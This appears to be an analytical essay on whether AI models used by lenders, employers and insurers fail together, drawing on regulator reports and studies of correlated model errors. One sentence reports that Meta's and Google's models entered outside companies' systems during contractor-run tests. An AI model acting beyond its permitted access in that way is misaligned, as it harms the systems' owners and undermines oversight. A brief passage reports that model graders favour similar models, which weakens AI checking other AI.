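In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and Bana (2026) examined 4 million real job applications from 3 million people, all screened by algorithms from a single vendor. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for rejection from all ten, which is more than chance would produce. Because the algorithms always give the same output for the same input, the researchers could also work out how each person would have fared at every other position. They found that applicants would need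 to apply widely to be sure that a human would consider them.

These results don't show how much of the problem comes from the vendor. Some applicants look weak to any employer, so some people would be rejected ten times even if ten separate vendors had screened them. Isolating the vendor's contribution would require comparing this market with a similar one in which employers use different vendors. The ten-position group is also unusual, since the average person in the data applied to fewer than two positions.

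*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that monoculture may not increase the number of people left without work. If every employer uses the same ranking, the next employer moves down the list once the top candidate is hired, so rejection by one employer does not mean rejection by all. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share a ranking, though they will probably be different people.

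This argument is weaker for loans, because lenders don't have a fixed number of loans to make. If a shared model puts a sound borrower below the cut-off at all ten lenders, no lender has to move down its list until it reaches her, so total lending falls. A fixed number of jobs is also a poor assumption in a pandemic, when employers can stop hiring.

### Counting suppliers layer by layer

The number of independent suppliers behind ten lenders' models depends on the part of the model. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers. The table summarises its assessment in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025).

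| Layer | Companies the FSB gives as examples | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, TSMC | The highest of any layer |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Alibaba, Google, Microsoft | High |
| Training data | None | Large firms have an advantage, because more users bring more data and better services |
| Foundation models | Thirteen, including Alphabet, Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI | Tends to be high, though freely downloadable models may reduce it |
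| Applications | None | Varies by use |

Counting the suppliers within each layer overstates their diversity. All four of the cloud companies in the table also appear on the FSB's list of foundation-model developers, so a lender that takes its cloud from one supplier and its model from another may still depend on a company it thought it had avoided. The layers are also linked financially. Chipmakers and cloud companies invest in AI laboratories, which then promise to buy their hardware and services, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar*. A collapse in AI share prices could therefore strain several layers at once and change the data that every bank's models receive.

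Lenders share other suppliers too. In the United States, three nationwide bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) keep the credit files that most lenders consult, and the CARES Act changed what all three recorded. Even competing AI developers may use the same outside testers. In 2026, Meta's and Google's models both entered outside companies' systems during tests run by the same contractor.

Few good figures on market shares exist. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate from Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England that the three largest suppliers provide 44 percent of the third-party AI models in UK finance, up from 18 percent in 2022. If ten lenders each rented one model, chose independently, and the three suppliers had equal shares, any given pair of lenders would have about a 6 percent chance of sharing one of these suppliers. The chance that at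 least two of the ten would share one is 88 percent. At the 2022 share, it would have been 32 percent.

A market share of 44 percent also leaves more than half of third-party models to other suppliers, and it excludes models that firms build for themselves. That exclusion matters for lenders because the FSB thinks dependence on outside suppliers is more common for generative AI than for other kinds. A bank that fits its own default model to its own records may not need a foundation model. Its main link to other banks is then that their records cover the same calm years.

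Financial firms can use AI widely without relying on it heavily. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, but only 5 percent of asset managers in a 2026 survey had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, gave the second figure in a speech covered in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. The FSB found in 2025 that financial firms seemed to make limited use of generative AI for critical functions.

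The ECB published its most recent paper on the subject, Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, on 18 November 2026. It covers banks' and asset managers' growing use of AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. EconoTimes reported in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) that the paper found the same technology can expose firms to shared risks even if they use it for different tasks. One bank's credit scoring and another's fraud detection could therefore fail together. A supplier's failure could also hurt the companies a bank lends to while it disrupts the bank, since about 20 percent of EU enterprises used AI in 2025.

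### A service that stops and a model that errs

A shared supplier can make its customers fail together in two ways. The service may stop, leaving them all without answers, or the model may keep running and give them all the same wrong answer. Customers notice a stoppage within minutes and can switch to a backup or human staff, but lenders may not notice a wrong prediction about who will repay a loan until payments fall due months later.

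Sharing chip or cloud suppliers mainly creates a risk that AI systems will stop working at the same time. Two lenders whose models run on the same chips have no particular reason to misjudge the same borrower. Shared training data mainly creates a risk that systems will make the same errors, and a shared foundation model creates both risks. The FSB makes a similar distinction, listing dependence on suppliers separately from market correlations, which include the use of common data and models.

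A lender that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers no longer depends on the developer to keep a service going. But if ten lenders download the same model, their ten separate services are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

The evidence about stoppages is much better. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. The failure did not involve AI, but it showed how widely one supplier's mistake can spread. In autumn 2026 a worldwide fault blocked Outlook and Teams, and Microsoft attributed it to a network problem, according to Playtech's *Băncile pot fi date peste cap și fără hackeri*.

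The ECB found that about a fifth of cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside suppliers, as CNA reported in *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). Suppliers are therefore a regular source of incidents, but the figure doesn't measure how often one supplier's fault affected several banks at once.

Governments can also stop a service. In June 2026 a US export-control directive covering two advanced AI models led their provider to suspend access, which suddenly cut off users in Europe. Lagarde said access to one model returned some weeks later, while the other remained open only to organisations that the US administration had vetted. A backup data centre would not have helped, because there was no technical failure.

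A war could bring similar restrictions, and some lenders would then lose their models in the same weeks that the remaining models began to receive unfamiliar data. A surge in demand could make this worse, since customers of one cloud compete for the same computers. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption across several firms or shared technologies (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

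Large suppliers can also make each of their customers safer while leaving the market as a whole more exposed. The ECB acknowledged that they often have better defences and better access to advanced AI than a bank would have alone, and the FSB warned that using too many suppliers can make a firm's systems hard to manage. Suppose ten lenders each run their own system, which is down 1 percent of the time, while a large supplier's system is down only 0.2 percent of the time. If all ten switch to the supplier, each cuts its downtime by four-fifths, but all ten are now down together for about 17 hours a year, which would practically never happen with ten independent systems.

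Current regulation deals mainly with interruptions in service. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets rules on technology suppliers, and a UK regime gives regulators direct oversight of suppliers whose disruption could affect several financial institutions, as Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* explains. If every bank used a credit model that ran without interruption but misjudged newly unemployed borrowers, that would not be a disruption in the ordinary sense.

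### Why insurers worry about simultaneous claims

Insurers also have reason to care whether AI failures are independent. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that cover losses from AI mistakes, and each has a 1 percent chance of a claim in a given year. The insurer expects ten claims a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about three, so more than about sixteen claims would be unusual. The insurer can set aside enough money to cover sixteen and still offer a reasonable price.

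If any two customers' claims instead had a correlation of 0.05, the insurer would still expect ten claims, but the standard deviation would rise to about 22. Most years would have fewer claims than before, and an occasional year would have fifty or a hundred. The insurer would have to hold far more capital against the same expected loss, and selling more policies of the same kind would help very little.

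Insurers usually limit the risk of many claims at once by spreading their business across places and industries, since a flood in one city doesn't cause claims in another. But a hospital, a law firm and a lender on three continents may all use the same foundation model, and a faulty update could produce claims from all of them in the same week. The insurer may not know which customers share a model, especially if they bought it as part of another product.

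### Whether shared suppliers mean shared errors

A short list of suppliers does not by itself show that errors are correlated. Two lenders can adapt the same foundation model with different records, give it different instructions and set different cut-offs for approval, so their errors may differ a good deal. Programs can also fail together without a common supplier, as the students' programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

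Regulators have little direct evidence to answer this. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Few respondents collected any data on AI-related market correlations. Some assessed the risk of correlated behaviour alongside supplier concentration, which comes close to assuming the link that the objection disputes. Central banks' warnings therefore rest more on reasoning about incentives and markets than on measurements of models making the same mistakes.

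In a simulation by ECB economists and their colleagues, agents using a simple form of trial-and-error learning coordinated closely and were prone to something like a bank run (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*). Agents based on large language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and unpredictable. So the kind of algorithm affects how alike AI systems act, which a count of suppliers would not show.

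The objection is weaker when lenders share a whole model and change little of it. If the model is deterministic and two lenders give it the same file, they get the same score, right or wrong. Researchers need to measure how quickly this similarity fades as lenders adapt the model, and how much would remain if they used different suppliers.

The correlations that *SynthAVE* found in product-label checks give a rough idea of how much using different suppliers helps. At those levels, ten models from one family would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent models, and ten models from ten families to about 2.5. Changing suppliers reduces the correlation, but most of it remains. If lenders' models behaved similarly, requiring every lender to use a different supplier would still leave a supervisor with the equivalent of fewer than three independent models. These figures come from a different task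 under ordinary conditions, so they can't show what would happen in a pandemic.

Shared data is probably harder to change than shared suppliers. A lender can move to another cloud, or rent a model from another developer, if it is willing to pay. But in 2019 no American lender could have bought records of how borrowers behave when the economy shuts down and Congress lets them postpone their payments, because no such records existed. Lenders could have invented scenarios, and some might have invented different ones, but data from earlier recessions would have misled them all in the same direction.

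## The view that failures would scatter, or be no worse than people's

Ten lenders with the same records from calm periods will not necessarily build the same model. When people lose their jobs because a government has closed their workplace, one lender's model may be too strict with them and another's too lenient. So some people expect AI failures in a crisis to scatter. A separate argument is that even if the models all fail together, the shock is to blame. Human experts and older statistical models have also failed together in such shocks, so AI may add little to the danger.

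### Models that agree until conditions change

The first argument rests on underspecification, which occurs when many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently under new conditions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested for this by training 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same photographs with the same method. They varied only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details of training such as the model's starting values.

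On ordinary test photographs the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9 percent correct with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, one of several stress tests, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on distorted ones.

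The team found something similar in a model that predicts kidney injury in hospital patients. Fifteen versions had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary records. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. These changes should matter little to a model that has learned about kidneys, but the versions got worse, and by different amounts. In two versions that differed only in their random seed, most of the decisions that changed in one were about different patients or moments from those that changed in the other.

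Language models can vary even more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the usual test. But they scored between 0 and 66.2 percent on sentences that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

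The effect persists in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times with different random seeds. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings. The version that did best on the first set did worst on the second.

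Models built by real organisations should differ more than these copies did, because organisations also choose different methods, settings and data. D'Amour and colleagues think that varying the seed reveals only part of the underspecification in a system. They also analysed a simplified neural network mathematically and found that a small change in the inputs, chosen to hurt one model, could triple that model's error while hardly affecting another that was just as accurate in ordinary conditions. If real shocks worked like that, a pandemic might ruin one lender's model and spare the other nine, but a pandemic isn't chosen to hurt a particular model.

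### Shared error and scattered error

Suppose each lender forecasts the default rate among its newly unemployed borrowers, and that the true rate is the same everywhere. We can split each model's error into two parts. The shared part, b, is the average error of all the models that competent teams might have built. The rest is the model's own departure from that average, which has a mean of zero and a variance of s². The expected squared error of a single forecast is b² + s². If a supervisor averages n separately built forecasts, the expected squared error is

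b² + s²/n

Averaging reduces the scattered error but not the shared error. The table illustrates this for ten lenders, using invented numbers in percentage points. "Typical error" means the square root of the expected squared error.

| | Shared error b | Scattered error s | Typical error of one model | Typical error of ten averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm times | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Shock with mostly scattered error | 2 | 5 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
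| Shock with mostly shared error | 5 | 2 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

A single model does equally badly in either shock, but having ten helps a great deal in one and hardly at all in the other. So people can agree that AI models will do badly in a crisis and still disagree about whether developing them separately offers any protection, depending on whether they expect the models' errors to be mostly shared or mostly independent.

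The formula applies to numerical forecasts. For decisions that are either right or wrong, disagreement has no fixed benefit. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) proves that the gain from combining such decisions always depends on the right answer. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's finding that a majority vote makes things worse when most of the possible programs are wrong.

The experiments on underspecification show that s grows under new conditions, but they don't show that b stays small. In the pixelation test, the spread between copies rose to 2.4 points while average accuracy fell by 56 points. Even a copy three standard deviations better than the average would have got only about 27 percent right. So the copies failed at the same time, though they could have made different mistakes. Another stress test used photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. Pairs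 of copies disagreed on 51 percent of these, compared with 25 percent of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. But they still agreed on 49 percent, and each copy was right on only 26 percent, so a typical pair must have given the same wrong answer on at least 23 percent.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, and the distinction helps predict which part of the error a shock will increase. In a structural failure, the training data contain a predictive relationship that doesn't hold elsewhere, so any model that fits the data well has to learn it. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. A rival team using the same photographs would probably have built a model with the same defect.

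A shock should therefore produce shared error when it breaks a relationship that is strong in everyone's records. In 2020, for example, lenders who had learned the link between unemployment and default well would have erred in the same direction. Errors should scatter more when the shock brings cases the records don't cover, such as a borrower whose whole industry has closed for the first time. Most shocks probably break some known relationships and also bring some new cases.

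Even a single training process can make some behaviour consistent and let other behaviour vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three versions of a large language model that differed only in their seed. All three reasoned entirely in Greek, as they were trained to, but they failed to give the requested answer line in 3 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the version. Measuring only the language of their reasoning would have missed this difference.

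More data doesn't necessarily reduce the scatter. When Ginjala and colleagues increased their training set from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings, the differences between seeds grew by about a third. Going to 960 hours, with more varied recordings, reduced the differences but didn't remove them, and the researchers couldn't tell whether variety or quantity was responsible. In lending, if companies all add records from the same earlier recession, their models may agree more closely about newly unemployed borrowers and all be wrong about them.

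Scattered failures can also form clusters. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies fell into two groups on one kind of trick sentence. One group used sentence structure and did fairly well, while the other more or less ignored word order and failed badly. If such groups were equally common among lenders' models, at least eight of ten lenders would land in the same group about 11 percent of the time.

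When AI systems share a supplier, some errors that would have been scattered become shared. D'Amour and colleagues trained five versions of BERT from scratch and adapted each one twenty times. Adaptations of the same version tended to be similar in how strongly they linked professions with gender. If ten lenders all adapt one foundation model, they get the same quirks, and averaging their forecasts doesn't remove them. The quirks would partly cancel out if each lender adapted a different version.

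### When scattered errors still do harm

Averaging reduces error only when someone can combine the forecasts. A bank supervisor can pool ten forecasts, but a patient in one hospital depends on that hospital's model. If ten hospitals' kidney models each miss a tenth of the patients at risk, the total number missed is the same whether the models miss different kinds of patient or the same kind. For each patient, the expected squared error is b² + s², however many other hospitals there are.

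If a shock scatters the models' errors widely, borrowers refused by one lender can apply to another, but lenders can still lose money. Those whose models are too lenient will attract people whom the others have refused. Some of these applicants are sound borrowers, but others will default, so lenient lenders end up with a disproportionate share of bad loans while strict ones turn away good customers. A supervisor who looks only at the average across models could miss these problems, because that average could still look accurate.

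### The record of human forecasters

The second argument is that even if AI systems fail together, few people would have done better without them. The record of economic forecasting supports this.

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. Output fell in 153 country-years. In April of the year before, the average private-sector forecast predicted a fall in only five of those cases. Forecasters then lowered their numbers too slowly, and in October of the recession year they still predicted growth in 35 cases. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) missed 147 of the recessions in its April forecasts and 40 in its October forecasts. A VoxEU column adds that forecasters' failure to predict turning points was not limited to the Great Recession and also appears in quarterly data.

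In the April before a recession, the private forecasts were too high by 5.85 percentage points on average, and so were the IMF's. Each private forecast in the study is an average of many forecasters' numbers, which removes most of the scattered error, so the 5.85 points are mainly shared error. The figure exaggerates the forecasters' bias because An and colleagues selected the years by their outcome, and even an unbiased forecaster would look too optimistic in years that turned out badly. But the private forecasts rarely erred the other way, wrongly predicting a recession in only eight of the 1,153 country-years without one.

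An and colleagues offer several possible reasons why forecasters miss recessions. The data may arrive late, economic models may be poor at producing unusual outcomes, and some recessions follow events nobody could have foreseen. Being wrong may also hurt a forecaster's reputation more than being right would help it. Of these reasons, only the worry about reputation is specific to people. Late data would affect an AI model just as much, and a model trained mostly on normal years would have much the same trouble with unusual outcomes.

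The inflation of 2021 is a cleaner case because nobody selected it from a long list of years, but it is still a single episode. Furman (2022), in *Why Did (Almost) Nobody See It Coming*, collected forecasts of that year's US core inflation, which excludes food and energy. The first-quarter forecasts were 1.8 percent from a survey of professional forecasters, 2.2 percent from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, 1.5 percent from the Congressional Budget Office and 1.4 percent from the New York Fed's mathematical model of the economy. Actual core inflation was 4.6 percent.

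These four forecasts averaged 1.7 percent, so their shared error was about 2.9 points, and their standard deviation was less than 0.4. In the formula, b² accounts for more than 98 percent of the average squared error. The survey and the committee's projection each summarise many people's views, which hides some of the scatter, but individuals were not far apart either. In May 2021 a group of 36 private forecasters put the chance of inflation above 4 percent at 0.5 percent, according to the South China Morning Post's *US inflation hits 39-year high*.

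Furman's explanation resembles a structural failure in a trained model. Economists commonly predicted inflation from unemployment, but the link was so weak in standard estimates that even an unemployment rate of 1 percent would have added only about 0.4 points to inflation. Forecasters who relied on that relationship, whether at a bank or in government, were in effect using much the same model and would all have predicted mild inflation.

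Other countries' forecasts were wrong in the same direction. Koch and Noureldin (2023), in *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*, found that the IMF's inflation forecasts for 2021 were too low by a world average of 1.7 points, whereas from 2010 to 2019 they had been too high by 0.1. Between January and October 2022, the IMF raised its forecasts for that year by 3.2 points on average, partly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By 2023 some forecasters were making the opposite mistake. Addis Fortune's *Why have inflation forecasts been so wrong* reports that in June of that year the Fed committee's projections for core inflation at the end of the year ranged from 3.6 to 4.5 percent, all above the outcome of 3.2.

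This is strong evidence against treating human judgment as naturally diverse, but weaker evidence that AI adds no shared error of its own. Economic forecasters all study one economy, use similar statistical tools and read one another's forecasts, whereas loan officers meet different applicants and may know their local employers. A large lender could once have had two hundred officers, each with a slightly different view of a restaurant owner. If a single model replaces them, their scattered errors become one error shared across the whole firm, even without counting the other nine lenders.

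People also correct themselves during a shock. By April of the recession year, the private forecasters in An and colleagues' study had cut their average error from 5.85 points to about 2, and by October to 0.4. In the third quarter of 2021, US forecasters doubled their estimate of that quarter's consumer-price inflation from 2.6 to 5.2 percent, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021). Forecasters could revise their estimates by reading the news, whereas a lender's model stays as wrong as it was on the first day until someone intervenes.

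### Overriding, switching off and retraining

An organisation's staff can overrule a model's decisions, its managers can switch the model off, and developers can retrain it on new data. If any of these works quickly, a shared error might last only a few weeks.

People can overrule a model only if there are enough of them to review its cases. Suppose a lender's model handles 4,000 applications a day and refers 5 percent of them, or 200, to staff, who can review no more than that. If a pandemic makes half of all applications unusual, the staff should review 2,000 a day. Some staff will be ill or at home looking after children, and the other nine lenders will be short of the same kind of people. The lender could refer fewer of the unusual applications, but then the model would decide most of the cases it is least fit to decide.

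The staff also need to know how to do the work. Officers who have spent five years checking a model's referrals may never have assessed an ordinary applicant from the beginning, and those who did so before the lender adopted the model may have left. A lender can maintain the skill by having people decide a share of applications without the model, but that costs money every year and looks wasteful until a shock comes.

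Even experienced staff may share the model's mistake. In early 2021 the New York Fed's model predicted core inflation of 1.4 percent. The Fed's committee, whose members were free to use their judgment, projected 2.2 percent, and the actual figure was 4.6 percent. If we treat the committee as a human check on the model, it corrected only a quarter of the model's error.

Switching the model off is simpler, but the lender must then decide what to do without it. It might go back to an older scoring formula, which it probably fitted to the same records, or stop lending until conditions settle. If all ten lenders stop in the same week, borrowers suffer a joint failure that no model directly caused.

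Retraining, which seems the most natural remedy, needs data that the shock has only begun to produce. A lender that counts a loan as a default after three missed payments has to wait at least three months to learn whether any new loan has defaulted. In 2020, the misleading entries in credit files made this harder.

Early data can also fit very different futures. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate this with the simplest standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of

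β − 1/D

The early case counts determine only this difference, not β and D separately. If infections are growing by about 10 percent a day, β = 0.6 with D = 2 fits the first weeks exactly as well as β = 0.15 with D = 20. But about 1.5 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 30 percent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that a model's predicted peak could vary by orders of magnitude depending on the arbitrary value from which its fitting began.

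Ten teams that retrain in the first month could therefore end up with scattered errors instead of a shared one, which would at least make their average more useful. Or they could all start from the same conventional value and be wrong together again. Epidemiologists address this problem with outside evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet. A lender could do the same by asking furloughed borrowers about their savings or by reading the relief law, but someone has to realise that the payment records are not enough.

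### Total harm with AI and without it

Both arguments are about what AI changes, so the fair comparison is between total harm with AI and total harm without it. Reliability engineers use independent models as a baseline, which is useful for measuring dependence, but no lender can actually use such models. Comparing performance only during the shock is not enough, because a system that does badly in a rare crisis may prevent many mistakes in the years between crises.

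Let q be the share of time spent in a shock, c the rate of wrong decisions in calm times and k the rate in a shock. Let w be how much more damage a wrong decision does in a shock than in calm times. Then the long-run harm is

H = (1 − q)c + qwk

Suppose there is a shock in one year out of twenty. Loan officers get 5 percent of decisions wrong in calm years and 15 percent in a shock, while an AI model gets 3 percent wrong in calm years and 25 percent in a shock. Over the long run, the officers make 5.5 mistakes per hundred decisions and the model makes 4.1. If every mistake does equal damage, the lender should use the model, even though it does much worse in a shock. The officers become the better choice once a mistake in a shock does more than 3.8 times as much damage as one in a calm year.

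Joint failure affects w because a wrong refusal does a borrower little harm if another lender will approve her, but a great deal if all ten lenders refuse her in the month she loses her job. If AI models make the same errors as each other more often than loan officers do, w is higher for the models, and the calculation should use a separate value for each group. Showing only that a model makes no more mistakes than people in a crisis compares the two values of k and leaves out w.

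The comparison also depends on what the AI replaces. Many lenders already used statistical scoring before they adopted newer models, so without AI they would have entered 2020 with formulas based on the same link between unemployment and default. The argument that AI's failures would be no worse is fairly convincing in that case. It is weaker where AI takes over decisions that many individuals used to make separately, because their mistakes were scattered and applicants had some chance of getting a different answer from someone else.

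## How often separately trained models make the same mistakes in ordinary conditions

If one lender's model wrongly rejects a borrower, applying to another lender helps only if that lender's model makes different mistakes. Most measurements of how often models make the same mistakes come from language models answering exam questions, because researchers can give hundreds of models the same questions and already know the right answers. None of these tests includes a shock, so they only measure how similar the models' mistakes are under ordinary conditions.

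### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It uses two public collections of test results. One is from Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models, and most of its questions have ten options. The other is from HELM, a Stanford University project that includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its questions have four options each.

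Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong option. On a four-option question, models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Expected matches if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33% |
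| Actual matches | 42.3% | 60% |
| Effect of coming from the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of having the same basic architecture | +7.6 points | Unknown |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

The last three rows come from regressions, which estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. They weaken the case that shared suppliers are the main problem. Models matched 27 to 30 points more often than they would by choosing at random, but coming from the same company accounts for only two to seven points. On HELM, accuracy has a much larger effect than company. If two lenders each replaced a mediocre model with an excellent one from a different developer, the new models might well share more of their remaining mistakes than the old ones did.

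Company names also don't always show what models have in common. In the HELM data, a Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated markets in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants on its list. With 20 firms using a variety of models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people at random and 75 percent if they had all used the same list. Some of these rejections may not have been mistakes, because some applicants may have suited none of the jobs. The simulation suggests that using many models gives applicants some, but far from all, of the protection that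 independent decisions would.

Random choice is also a poor baseline for the exam-question figures, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who don't know that the capital of Australia is Canberra mostly say Sydney. Suppose 80 percent of wrong answers to a question go to one tempting option and 10 percent to each of the other two. When two models that choose independently are both wrong, they would then pick the same wrong answer 66 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), which is more than the 60 percent on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for some wrong answers being closer to correct, or for some questions being harder than others.

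### Similarity and accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using a measure of their own. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

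A score of zero means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. To find the chance agreement, the measure assumes that each model spreads its wrong answers evenly. If two models put average probabilities p₁ and p₂ on the right answer, and each question has k options,

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

Two models that are each right 80 percent of the time on four-option questions would agree by chance at a rate of 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they actually agree 75 percent of the time, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.28. The observed agreement can also account for confidence. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.8 and 0.2, their agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, rather than 1.

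Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group, leaving out any from the same developer. Similarity rose with accuracy on two sets of questions. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty did not contribute significantly to the rise.

The similarity could matter to a lender that uses one company's model to check another's. In the same study, nine models graded other models' answers without access to the correct ones, and they gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of the nine marked 71 percent of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, compared with 67 percent for a more capable model from another developer. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller model had scored 41 percent and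 the more capable one 51 percent.

Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of the link between accuracy and similarity. Suppose 3 percent of the official answers on a two-option test are wrong, and two models each make independent mistakes on 5 percent of questions. When the official answer is wrong, both models will usually give the true answer and be marked wrong. Their marked errors would have a correlation of 0.33, even though their real mistakes are independent. As models improve, errors in the key account for a larger share of their marked errors. These apparent joint failures are harmless, but distinguishing them from real ones requires expensive checking by hand.

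### Forecasts and the outcome they share

Exam questions are a long way from predicting whether someone will repay a loan. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, came closer by testing three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. They came from Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts, and all had known outcomes by the time of the test. Each model gave a probability, and its error was that probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Spiro concluded that the three were in effect one oracle with some noise, worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. (The usual formula gives 1.2.)

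This measure has a serious problem because it subtracts the same outcome from both forecasts. Any forecast between 0 and 1 is too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't, so all the models err in the same direction on any question, whatever they know and however they were built.

To see how much correlation this creates, suppose two forecasts have nothing to do with each other or with the outcome. If the outcomes have variance V and each set of forecasts has variance F, the correlation of the errors is

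V / (V + F)

If 40 percent of the events happen, V is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Suppose the forecasts have a variance of 0.07, meaning they typically lie about 26 percentage points from their average. Two forecasters who share nothing would then have a correlation of 0.24/0.31, or 0.77, the same figure as the study's main finding.

Someone might object that such forecasters would know nothing, while the real models knew a fair amount. Their average squared errors were between 0.16 and 0.18, and knowing nothing would have given at least 0.31 with these variances. A fairer comparison is with forecasters who are as accurate as the models, each with a separate clue to the outcome and no other connection. If a forecast rises by b on average when the event happens, and E is the variance of its error, the correlation of two such forecasters' errors is

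(1 − b)²V / E

Removing the models' bias from their squared errors leaves E at about 0.16. With V and F unchanged, b is then about 0.31, and independence would produce a correlation of 0.71. If the forecasts were more spread out, with a variance of 0.10, it would produce 0.59. The models' correlation of 0.77 is probably higher than independence would produce, but perhaps by only 0.06 to 0.18. The formula for the effective number of independent models should therefore not treat all of the 0.77 as shared error.

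The same objection applies to Spiro's comparison with people, whose forecasting errors usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, according to an earlier study. A fair comparison would need the correlation between individual human forecasters on the same 568 questions. The objection also applies to the résumé ratings in the study by Kim and colleagues, because the researchers subtracted the same human rating from both models' scores. In that study, the average pair of models from different companies had an error correlation of about 0.65.

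The forecasting study is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 points on average. Luck in the outcomes is an unlikely explanation, because with 568 questions it would typically move these figures by only about two points. The average of the three models' forecasts would still be about 11 points too high. This error is part of b, the shared error in the earlier formula for pooled forecasts, and b matters more for a supervisor than the correlation does. The Metaculus community's forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models', with an average squared error of 0.084.

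Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from people. Across five topics, the models' average errors correlated at 0.87 with the errors human forecasters made before ChatGPT appeared. But five topics is a very small sample, and the human and model errors were again calculated by subtracting largely the same outcomes, which can itself make them correlate. The models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) are now old, and they may have seen some of the answers in training. All three were extremely confident and right on 27 percent of the questions, although leaving those questions out hardly changed the correlation.

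### What counts as independent

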